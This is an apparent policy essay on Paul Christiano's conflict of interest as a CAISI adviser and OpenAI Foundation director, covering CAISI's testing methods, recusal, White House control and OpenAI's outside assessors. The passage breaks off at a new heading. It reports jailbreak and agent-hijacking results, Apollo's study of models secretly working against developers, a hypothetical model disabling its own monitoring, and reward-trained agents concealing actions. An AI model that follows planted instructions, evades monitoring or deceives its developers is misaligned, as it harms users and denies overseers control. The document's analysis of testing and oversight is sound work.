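CAISI can easily get access to an open-weight model. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For access to an unreleased American model, CAISI needs the developer's permission. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement under which CAISI tested OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user.

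In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement soon disappeared from its website. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that White House officials had ordered its removal while they completed an executive order on AI. Neither this report nor Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also describes the removal, indicates whether the agreements survived. CAISI also has a recent agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluations of AI that the government might buy.

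An adviser could affect which developer CAISI approaches, how long before a launch it asks for a model, and whether it asks for a version without the usual safeguards. The recusal should keep Christiano out of all these decisions, but it may not stop him from advising on general priorities. For example, without taking part in any evaluation, he could argue that the centre should spend most of its time on Chinese models, which would leave less time for OpenAI's.

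### Designing and running the tests

The choice of tests can change the result considerably. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on the nine that CAISI used. CAISI's benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers were unlikely to have trained on two of them, including PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

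CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a method from research on school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties from the test results, then converts each model's ability to points. Each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

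CAISI gives the five subjects equal weight. This is reasonable, but different weights could have produced a smaller gap. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not choose them by their results, which leaves less room for anyone's preferences, including an adviser's, to influence the comparison.

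The way a test is run can also affect its results. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. In its capability tests, CAISI disabled some safeguards on GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, because a refusal does not show whether a model could have done the task. It turned them back on for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to test how well the safeguards worked.

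Christiano's recusal clearly covers decisions about how to test a particular model. General methods are harder to classify. NIST lists a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models among the centre's publications, and anyone who helps write such a paper could influence the ranking of every later model without taking part in an evaluation. A sensible reading of the footnote would let Christiano comment on statistics but keep him away from benchmarks that CAISI intends to use on OpenAI or its competitors. If he saw PortBench's hidden test cases, he could help OpenAI prepare for them, perhaps without meaning to.

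### Interpreting and reporting the results

Most readers will see a few headline numbers, so it matters who chooses them. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way around a model's restrictions), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their tasks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that "American AI dominates".

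The results on cost depended more on which models CAISI compared. In 2025 one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for similar performance and price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. An adviser who helped set those criteria would help determine whether an OpenAI product looked expensive.

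Some results can also be fairly summarized in more than one way. In one CAISI test, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. CAISI described the model's safeguards and security as "mixed", which seems fair. The recusal should cover Christiano's comments on a draft of such a report. It is less clear whether he could help write a general policy on which results the centre should treat as alarming.

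If CAISI finds a problem with an American model, it can tell the developer privately. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the AI agent, and about half their attempts succeeded. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computers the agent could access during that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

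An adviser could influence how quickly CAISI reports such a flaw, how much detail it gives, and whether it warns other developers whose products may have the same weakness. Christiano's recusal keeps him out of these discussions at CAISI, but he may read the same findings at OpenAI as a member of the SSC. That is acceptable for a finding about OpenAI's own model, but it would be a serious problem if CAISI included comparisons with other companies' unreleased models.

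An adviser may have little influence over the last step, publication. In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times. The recusal would stop Christiano from arguing for or against releasing a particular report, but perhaps not from advising on whether the centre should publish reports at all.

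### Guidance, staffing and budgets

Some of the centre's work relates to evaluations but does not test any model. For example, under its new name, CAISSI, it has published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. OpenAI had a very public incident of this kind in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The footnote does not settle whether Christiano may work on guidance for the whole industry, and it is not publicly known whether he contributed to this document.

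Staffing is another gap, because an adviser who recommends a new head of testing is not evaluating a model, even though that person may run evaluations for years. Even the centre's budget could count as OpenAI-related, because OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Stopping Christiano from saying that a small office needs more staff would be excessive, but he could reasonably stay out of choosing the people who will test OpenAI's models. The Commerce Department could settle most of these cases with a written list of permitted and prohibited work.

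### What he already knows

Recusal cannot remove knowledge that Christiano acquired before it began. He had helped evaluate frontier models at the centre, and Transformer still described him as the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, about two months before he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board. He may therefore have known a good deal about competitors' unreleased models, although it is not public which ones he worked on.

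Some of that knowledge, such as a competitor's launch date or an unreleased model's test score, will lose most of its value once the model is on sale and outsiders can test it. Knowledge of how a competitor's safeguards fail, or how the competitor responds when a government tester finds a problem, could remain useful for longer. Federal rules prohibit Christiano from using non-public government information for OpenAI's benefit, but compliance depends largely on his own care. Officials who leave government for industry raise the same concern, but Christiano remained an adviser, so he could keep learning about the government's plans if the recusal did not work properly.

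His colleagues might also defer to his views without consulting him, which no recusal rule can prevent. Christiano wrote in September that training AI agents to maximise reward might lead them to undermine human control and conceal what they have done. A CAISI analyst who saw ambiguous signs of this behaviour in a competitor's model would know roughly what Christiano would think, and might want the approval of a respected senior colleague.

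It is hard to say how worrying this is. Christiano's opinions would be just as public if he had left the government, and analysts ought to read good research whoever wrote it. His known views do not obviously favour OpenAI either, since he thinks the whole industry is doing too little to reduce the risks. Deference would be more harmful if colleagues applied his high standards to OpenAI's competitors but were more lenient with the company he was helping to oversee. A second reviewer who had not worked closely with him would offer some protection against this.

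A written screen would keep most new test data and draft reports away from Christiano, but it would not affect what he already remembers. Because his recusal is broad, a breach is easier to spot. If staff found his comments on any draft evaluation, they would know the recusal had been breached.

### The cost to a small office

CAISI has few people to spare. Its $10 million annual budget had not grown since fiscal year 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told a House hearing that testing experts were hard to recruit when they could earn more in the private sector. He wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". If they come from AI companies and later return to them, conflicts like Christiano's will be fairly common.

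Transformer reported that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, and named Christiano as an example. Excluding him from every evaluation therefore deprives CAISI of valuable expertise, though less so if he is now only an occasional adviser. The blanket recusal still seems justified, because competitors might share less with CAISI if he took part, but a small office could not sustain many arrangements like it.

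More money would help CAISI manage recusals, because with several specialists in each field it could more easily reassign an evaluation when one of them had a conflict. The House bill that would write CAISI into law provides $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million.

### White House control

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) described a weakened centre with no permanent leader and a budget about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, so the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

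The centre still published some research after the June order, although the AP reported that it had stopped. NIST's list of publications in late November included the GLM-5.2 report, dated 8 July, and an entry on that model's successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. But the models that the centre named in its 2026 reports were Chinese. The public therefore still learned how Chinese models compared with American ones, but much less about what the government had found when it tested new American models for safety.

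Critics told the AP that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the White House could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The second view has some merit, because CAISI had little influence before. According to Transformer, it played only a minor part in the administration's decisions to restrict exports of two Anthropic models and to delay, then approve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But a technical office can gain influence without letting the White House decide which results it publishes.

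The AP's article includes no response from the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and instead pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned. In October the news website The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA's summary, a senior Commerce official told The Information anonymously that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. This account of how the arrangement began does not address the concern about independence.

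These changes also make Christiano's recusal harder to supervise. If staff report to one department on paper and to a White House office in practice, a screener at NIST may not know whom the White House has asked for advice. By September, the administration had also not published the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how far a poor result could delay a competitor's release, which matters to the legal case for recusal.

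Christiano's conflict of interest is probably a smaller threat to the centre's independence than officials' power to stop a report because its findings are inconvenient. His recusal can keep him from favouring OpenAI, but it does not limit that power.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders can also examine an AI company's work without joining its board or the government. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose researchers would study its internal models and safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the researchers may get model checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and interviews with staff, depending on the task. Zvi Mowshowitz described the terms in more detail in his newsletter, thezvi.

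| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints and records from that run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
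| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, test results and safety documents | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo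 may report the refusal.

These terms let Apollo publish what it finds, which a board observer usually cannot do. It can also examine training records that a company would rarely show its directors. But assessors do not attend board meetings, so they may find a dangerous behaviour without learning whether the directors knew about it or why they accepted the risk.

Critics compared the agreements with Sam Altman's pledge in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she argued that employees help outside researchers find what they have missed. If an employee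 OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also considered the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access before he left, and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed the three over how they shared information with outside safety researchers. He warned that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to the assessors.

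Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had too much say over which people and evidence the assessors could see. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) It also pointed out how little time outside investigators had after the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers described the agents' work as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

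OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. That reply is reasonable, and METR and Transluce may get broader second assessments, although METR's depends on an agreement about its scope. But the critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who could not use Slack and needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary access to the company.

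Mowshowitz thought the four projects were worthwhile, but noted that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments. That leaves the task largely to the SSC, whose members can see the company's decisions but cannot publish them as freely as Apollo can publish its findings.

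## Conflicts on the company's side

Christiano's recusal covers only his work for the government. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so he owes it a director's duties under Delaware law, and these can conflict with his obligations to CAISI. Other SSC members also have outside interests, mostly commercial, and OpenAI has published little about how it handles them.

### Serving two masters

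Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries, and must meet Delaware's standards of loyalty and care. Loyal directors keep the board's confidential information to themselves, do not use it for anyone else, and tell their fellow directors about any interest of their own before the board decides.

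In *HMG/Courtland Properties v. Gray* (1999), two directors of a property company had interests in a group that was buying its buildings. One disclosed his interest and abstained. The other, Lee Gray, negotiated the sales for the company without telling the board that he was also one of the buyers, and the Delaware Court of Chancery found him liable for fraud.

The best-known case on directors with two loyalties is *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. Signal, a conglomerate, owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to write a study for Signal. The study concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be good for Signal, which offered $21. UOP's independent directors never saw the study, although the $3 difference was worth more than $17 million to the minority shareholders.

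Signal's representatives on the UOP board abstained from the vote on the merger, but the court still found the deal unfair. It held that a person who sits on two boards owes each company undiluted loyalty, and that Delaware has no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties. The companies could have avoided the problem by having a committee of independent directors negotiate, or by keeping the conflicted directors out of the matter altogether.

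*Weinberger* applies to Christiano's position only by analogy. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that corporate law, not the stricter law of trusts, governs the directors of a charitable corporation, so the basic duty of loyalty is much the same at a nonprofit. But a charity has no shareholders to sue over a bad deal, so the attorney general usually enforces the duty. CAISI is not a company with a board, and Christiano's obligations to it come from federal ethics law. Since 2025, a Delaware statute has also protected many conflicted transactions if informed, disinterested directors approve them, which makes *Weinberger*'s language about safe harbours less absolute.

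The case more closely fits the nine people who sit on both OpenAI boards. If the Foundation and the Group disagreed about which staff and computing resources the Group should provide, those nine would be on both sides of the negotiation. Kolter and Christiano are the obvious members for an independent committee of the kind the court recommended. On any subject that Christiano has to avoid, the Foundation would have only Kolter for that role.

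The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an employee of the company helps teach the charity's directors how to supervise the company. The requirement does not apply to Kolter or Christiano, who are directors only of the Foundation. The memorandum does not require similar training for a director who also works for a government.

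### Three decisions in the boardroom

The cases below are invented, and OpenAI's internal rules might lead to different answers.

If OpenAI's managers ask the SSC to approve an agreement that would let CAISI test an unreleased model for four weeks before launch, Christiano should tell the committee that he advises CAISI, leave before the discussion and not vote. He should also leave if the Group's board discusses the agreement, even though he has no vote there, because he might hear the directors talk about which information to hold back or how long a test they would accept if CAISI insisted. He would then know the company's negotiating position while working for CAISI, and if he spoke he might reveal CAISI's position.

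Before he leaves, he can answer questions using public information, such as CAISI's descriptions of its methods in its reports. He should pass on nothing else in either direction. This is a loss to OpenAI, since few people know better how much time and access a good test needs. Once CAISI has sent OpenAI its results, he can usually read them, discuss them and vote on what the company should do about the model.

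A proposed federal rule is less clear-cut. Suppose the Commerce Department publishes a draft that would require developers to test their largest models before release, and the Foundation's board discusses OpenAI's public comments on it. If Christiano had no part in the draft and knows nothing unpublished about it, he can stay, speak and vote. If he worked on it, he should leave, because he could hardly advise on the comments without drawing on the department's private reasoning. He should not sign the comments or present them to officials in either case. He may tell the other directors what he thinks of the public draft, but not which parts officials would be willing to drop, and he may not tell CAISI which parts OpenAI would privately accept.

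Because the Foundation exists for its mission, he could be loyal to it and still vote to support a rule that made AI safer but cost the Group money. A director of an ordinary company would find that vote harder to justify. Another director on his board could also be acting loyally in opposing the rule, on the grounds that the Foundation's stake in the Group pays for its charitable work and the loss would be too great.

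The hardest case is one where the company wants to keep a danger to itself. For example, staff might tell the SSC that an unreleased model disabled part of its monitoring during training. Managers want several weeks to investigate before they tell anyone outside the company, while Christiano thinks CAISI should know now. He should stay, argue for disclosure and vote, because overseeing how OpenAI handles such a finding is the committee's job.

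But he should not call a colleague at CAISI. That would ordinarily breach his duty of confidentiality to the Foundation, and it would involve him in an OpenAI-related matter at the agency, which he has promised to avoid. He should instead persuade the SSC to have the company report the finding through its usual contacts. The committee could also refuse to approve the model's release until the company does so.

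The law might require OpenAI to report the finding. SB 53, in force in California since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If the finding counted as such an incident, the directors' duty of loyalty would support reporting it, since Delaware directors may not knowingly let their corporation break the law.

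If the SSC voted against disclosure and no law required it, Christiano could have his dissent recorded in the minutes and take the question to the full Foundation board. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the California Attorney General twice a year, and he could ask them to raise the question at one of those meetings.

Telling the government without the board's permission would be much riskier. Federal trade secrets law protects someone who discloses a secret to an official in confidence, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it would not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53's whistleblower protections are for employees who work on safety risks, which probably excludes an outside director. He could resign and state publicly that he disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but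 he would still have to keep the finding confidential.

### OpenAI's conflict policy and its record

OpenAI promised California that it would have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but it has not published them. For years the nonprofit stated in its tax filings that the public could see its conflict policy on request, but OpenAI declined when Wired asked for a copy in early 2024. The board that took over after Altman's brief dismissal tightened the rules and set up an audit committee, but never made the details public, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell who decides whether a director has a conflict, whether a director with a conflict must leave the room, or how the policy treats a government job.

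OpenAI does not publish a list of recusals either, so the public record consists mostly of interviews and leaks. Some early directors dealt with conflicts by resigning. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Holden Karnofsky left in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, resigned in March 2023 because of his interests in other AI startups.

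Bret Taylor chose recusal instead. In February 2024, about three months after he became OpenAI's chair, he launched Sierra, a startup that builds AI chatbots for businesses and had already raised $110 million. He told Fortune (2024) that he would recuse himself where the two companies' interests might overlap, and that he saw no inherent conflict because his job at OpenAI was "governance", not daily operations.

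That distinction seems weak, because a board's governance decisions include the company's strategy, and an AI company's strategy affects the startups that buy its models or compete with its products. OpenAI has since begun selling tools that businesses can use to build their own agents, which brings it closer to Sierra's market. Two months before Sierra's launch, the corporate governance expert Nell Minow warned that conflicts of this kind were "unlikely to be mitigated with recusal from particular briefings or votes" (Fortune, 2023), because AI affects every part of a company's operations and strategy. Taylor may have kept his promise, but OpenAI has not published what he recused himself from.

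The memorandum requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, but it similarly leaves the Group's own board to decide who meets that test.

### Altman and Helion

Sam Altman's investment in Helion, a nuclear fusion startup, shows how little a formal recusal can achieve. Altman has been a shareholder since 2014 and has a significant part of his wealth invested in the company. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that he had asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion after the startup fell behind on its technical promises and began running short of cash. Mint carries the full report under the title *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests and his*.

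Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, according to Business Today's summary. The deal would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, and greatly increased the value of his own shares. He also asked SoftBank, which was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, to back Helion.

Altman was recused from OpenAI's formal decisions on Helion, but he had already proposed the investment, and the employees who reviewed it knew that their chief executive wanted it. Some were uneasy, and those who examined the proposal had doubts about its viability. A recusal that begins at the vote comes too late, because by then the conflicted person may have chosen what is voted on and made his preference clear. The court in *Weinberger* raised a similar objection.

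Mint also reports that Altman sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket company in which he held shares through his family office. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so his financial interests lie largely in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI.

Altman's disclosures to the board were in dispute long before the Helion proposal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him in 2023, accused him of repeated dishonesty in an interview that Hetzner (2024) covered. She complained, among other things, that he had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in AI companies. Directors need to know what a colleague owns to decide whether he should recuse himself.

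A stock market listing would require OpenAI to disclose significant transactions with its directors and executives. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's confidential IPO filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments. OpenAI submitted the draft in May 2026, but Altman said in September that the company would not go public that year. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, the filing need not become public until 15 days before OpenAI starts presenting the shares to investors. The disclosures could therefore remain private until well into 2027, or indefinitely if OpenAI withdraws the filing. They would also deal mainly with money, so they might reveal nothing about a director's unpaid government work.

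### The outside ties of SSC members

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks. When OpenAI appointed him in August 2024, it praised his research on automated methods for evaluating how robust AI models are, which is closely related to Gray Swan's work. Four months later, OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model included results from Gray Swan's testing arena, where people compete to get around models' safeguards.

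If the SSC relied on a Gray Swan test to approve a release, Kolter, its chair, would be judging the work of a company he helped to found. Gray Swan might also gain business if the committee demanded more outside testing. Neither problem makes Kolter unsuitable, since anyone with his knowledge of AI security would probably have worked with such companies. But he should stay out of decisions to hire Gray Swan, and another member should lead the discussion when its results are disputed.

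Adam D'Angelo, who was also on the SSC in 2024, co-founded Quora, whose Poe service has sold access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. A delay to an OpenAI model, or early knowledge of its abilities, could matter to that business. Commercial conflicts on the committee therefore predate Christiano's conflict and are in some ways more ordinary.

Christiano has ties to METR as well as CAISI. METR, one of the organisations OpenAI has engaged to study its models, began as the evaluations team at ARC, which Christiano founded. The team separated from ARC and took its current name in late 2023. As an SSC member, he may now have to decide how seriously OpenAI should take METR's findings about the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

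The shared history alone does not seem a good reason for him to recuse himself. METR has been independent for almost three years, and a director who knows how its researchers work can ask them better questions. But he might trust their methods too readily, or OpenAI's managers might dismiss a critical report as the work of his former colleagues. It would be enough for him to disclose the connection and let another member lead the review. A decision about paying METR or renewing its access would be a stronger case for recusal, especially if he had any current personal or financial tie to METR. If ARC applied to the Foundation for a grant, he should stay out of the decision because he founded ARC.

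### Christiano's 2021 exit agreement

OpenAI's standard exit agreement used to bar departing employees from criticising the company for life. Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a congresswoman, noted in a letter to Altman that a former employee who broke this promise could lose all vested equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the same year, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, only five of whom had publicly reported being released from it. It named Christiano, by then the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, among former staff who might have signed. The post argued that the public could hardly trust people bound by such promises to evaluate AI companies.

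In September 2026, Christiano confirmed in reply to a LessWrong commenter that he had signed the standard agreement, and acknowledged that he had not addressed the matter publicly before. Another commenter cited a critical summary that described a further lifelong promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors. Christiano said he disagreed with that summary's legal and practical analysis.

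By his account, he held no OpenAI equity when he entered government in 2024, so OpenAI could not have punished him by taking away his shares, but the promise might still have bound him. In May 2024, about a month after he started, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from these clauses unless the obligation was mutual. If the release applied to him, the promise overlapped with his government work for only about a month.

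The agreement probably has little effect on him today, but the criticism of his silence about it is fair. The clauses were national news in 2024, when he led safety at an agency that tests OpenAI's models, and a short public statement would have answered the question. One commenter took his silence as evidence that he might not blow the whistle. Another, who had trusted that he would resign and explain why if OpenAI behaved badly, found his account reasonable.

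### What a director can say in public

Delaware law does not forbid directors from criticising their organisation, provided they protect its confidential information and act in good faith, but boards often expect more restraint. According to Fortune (2024), before the board dismissed Altman in 2023, he rebuked Toner over an AI safety paper she co-authored that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Toner was a voting director of the nonprofit, as Christiano is now.

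The former OpenAI employee who criticised Christiano's appointment on LessWrong expected this kind of pressure to work. He resigned from Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers, because he thought Christiano's views had influenced its strategy more than anyone else's.

Others defended a division of labour between insiders and independent voices, which works only if enough people remain outside. One commenter wanted to know Christiano's views on new developments and could not think of a good substitute. They also found it strange that experts should have to choose between influence and a public voice.

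Christiano's statement partly supports both sides. He wrote that most people could die if developers built superintelligence without much better alignment. Few company directors write anything so alarming about their own industry. But commenters also discussed a note in which he apparently told readers he was softening his writing because of his new position.

Christiano wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular". In the same statement he said he was encouraged that the SSC, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking these issues seriously. He may well be right, but readers can't know whether he would have felt free to write the opposite.

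### Whether the dual role is worth the conflict

The case for putting Christiano on the SSC is strong. He has led alignment research at OpenAI and worked on government evaluations, and very few people have done both. A committee of part-time directors depends heavily on what the company's staff tell it, so it needs someone who can notice a missing test or a result that looks too good. His government experience should also help the committee understand what a CAISI test can miss, so it does not mistake a good result for proof that a model is safe.

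Most of these benefits would remain if he left CAISI. OpenAI needs his knowledge and judgement rather than his government title, and as a former official he would have fewer reasons to leave board discussions. The argument for keeping both jobs therefore depends mainly on what CAISI gains. It keeps an expert it might struggle to replace, but his recusal excludes him from much of its work.

Divided loyalty is manageable for an SSC member if the conflicts are limited to a few identifiable subjects, such as access agreements with CAISI. It is more serious if OpenAI's relations with the government take up much of the board's time, as they probably will while testing rules are unsettled. The Foundation would then lose his advice on some of the questions he understands best.

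Borrowed credibility is harder to manage, because it does not depend on what Christiano does in meetings. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment as a director, it called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate." Politicians and customers may take his presence as a sign that OpenAI is safe, even though he has disclaimed any endorsement. His government title could add to that impression. Federal ethics rules forbid officials to let others use their titles in a way that implies the government endorses their private activities. The Foundation listed the job among several biographical details, which is probably acceptable, but many readers would still notice that OpenAI's new director advises the government's testers.

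Christiano could reduce this risk by publishing his disagreements with OpenAI where confidentiality allows, and the Foundation could help by stating that its directors are free to do so. Otherwise, it will be hard to refute critics' fear that he has traded away his freedom to speak publicly, even if he is the most demanding member of the committee in private. On balance, his appointment to the SSC looks like a good decision, but the case for his also remaining a CAISI adviser is considerably weaker.

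## Alternatives to recusal and the evidence on them

Christiano faced a similar conflict between roles at an AI company and in the US government in 2024, and that time he gave up the company role. Other AI advisers have kept an outside role by selling their shares, getting a waiver or disclosing their interests. Most of the evidence on how conflicts affect advice comes from outside AI, particularly from the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines.

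### Resignation from Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which describes the body that helps choose the company's directors, lists Christiano and Jason Matheny among the trust's five initial trustees. Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments, stepped down in December 2023, and Christiano stepped down in April 2024. Anthropic later explained both departures in a note on its website, which a commenter quoted under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024).

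According to the note, Matheny left "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Anthropic did not say that Christiano left because of a conflict of interest, but that is a safe inference. If he had stayed, he would have helped choose a company's directors while leading safety work at a government agency that tests such companies' models. He told a journalist by email that he had resigned before taking the job.

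Matheny's resignation was the more cautious of the two, because RAND is not a regulator and the conflicts were only potential. But legislators might have discounted RAND's advice on AI if its chief executive also had a say in who ran Anthropic.

Resigning ends a person's powers and duties at an organisation, along with his access to its new confidential information. Anyone can easily check that he has left by looking at the list of trustees. But he still knows what he learned there and may still feel loyal to his former colleagues. This is why the federal appearance rule covers some relationships for a year after they end, so Christiano may have had to stay out of some work on Anthropic's models until April 2025.

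The two resignations reduced the trust's expertise in AI safety. Stein-Perlman described Matheny and Christiano as its two AI safety experts and thought it "maybe quite concerning" that nobody had replaced them by the end of May 2024. In 2026 another commenter listed the trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, and considered foreign policy and economic disruption better represented than the loss of human control over AI, which is Christiano's subject. The conflict rules only partly explain this gap, because the remaining trustees could have elected another alignment researcher.

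A trustee may also leave to join the company he has been overseeing. Tino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor, became a trustee in January 2026 and has since stepped down to work for Anthropic. He could not hold both roles, because an employee paid by Anthropic would not be a financially disinterested trustee. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions on the trust. But resignation cannot address the conflict that arises earlier, if a trustee hopes for a job at the company while he is still choosing its directors.

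### Christiano's choices in 2024 and 2026

Christiano's tie to Anthropic in 2024 was much weaker than his tie to OpenAI is now. He was one of Anthropic's trustees, who served one-year terms and in spring 2024 elected only one of its five directors. He gave up that role. In 2026 he took a directorship, a place on the SSC and an observer seat at OpenAI while remaining in government.

Christiano does not explain in his statement on joining OpenAI why he resigned in one case and recused himself in the other. The most likely reason is that his government job had changed. A part-time adviser to a testing centre can recuse himself from testing if the centre has other work for him, but its head of AI safety hardly can.

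The 2024 resignation shows that he could separate the two kinds of work when he had to, though it does not prove that the 2026 arrangement is wrong. If he resigned from CAISI now, he could participate fully in the SSC's discussions of government testing, except where they drew on confidential government information. If he left the Foundation instead, the government would no longer treat the Foundation's stake in OpenAI as his interest, but he would probably have to stay out of OpenAI matters for another year. Resigning from CAISI seems better because only his OpenAI role gives him real authority.

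### Divestment: Ian Hogarth

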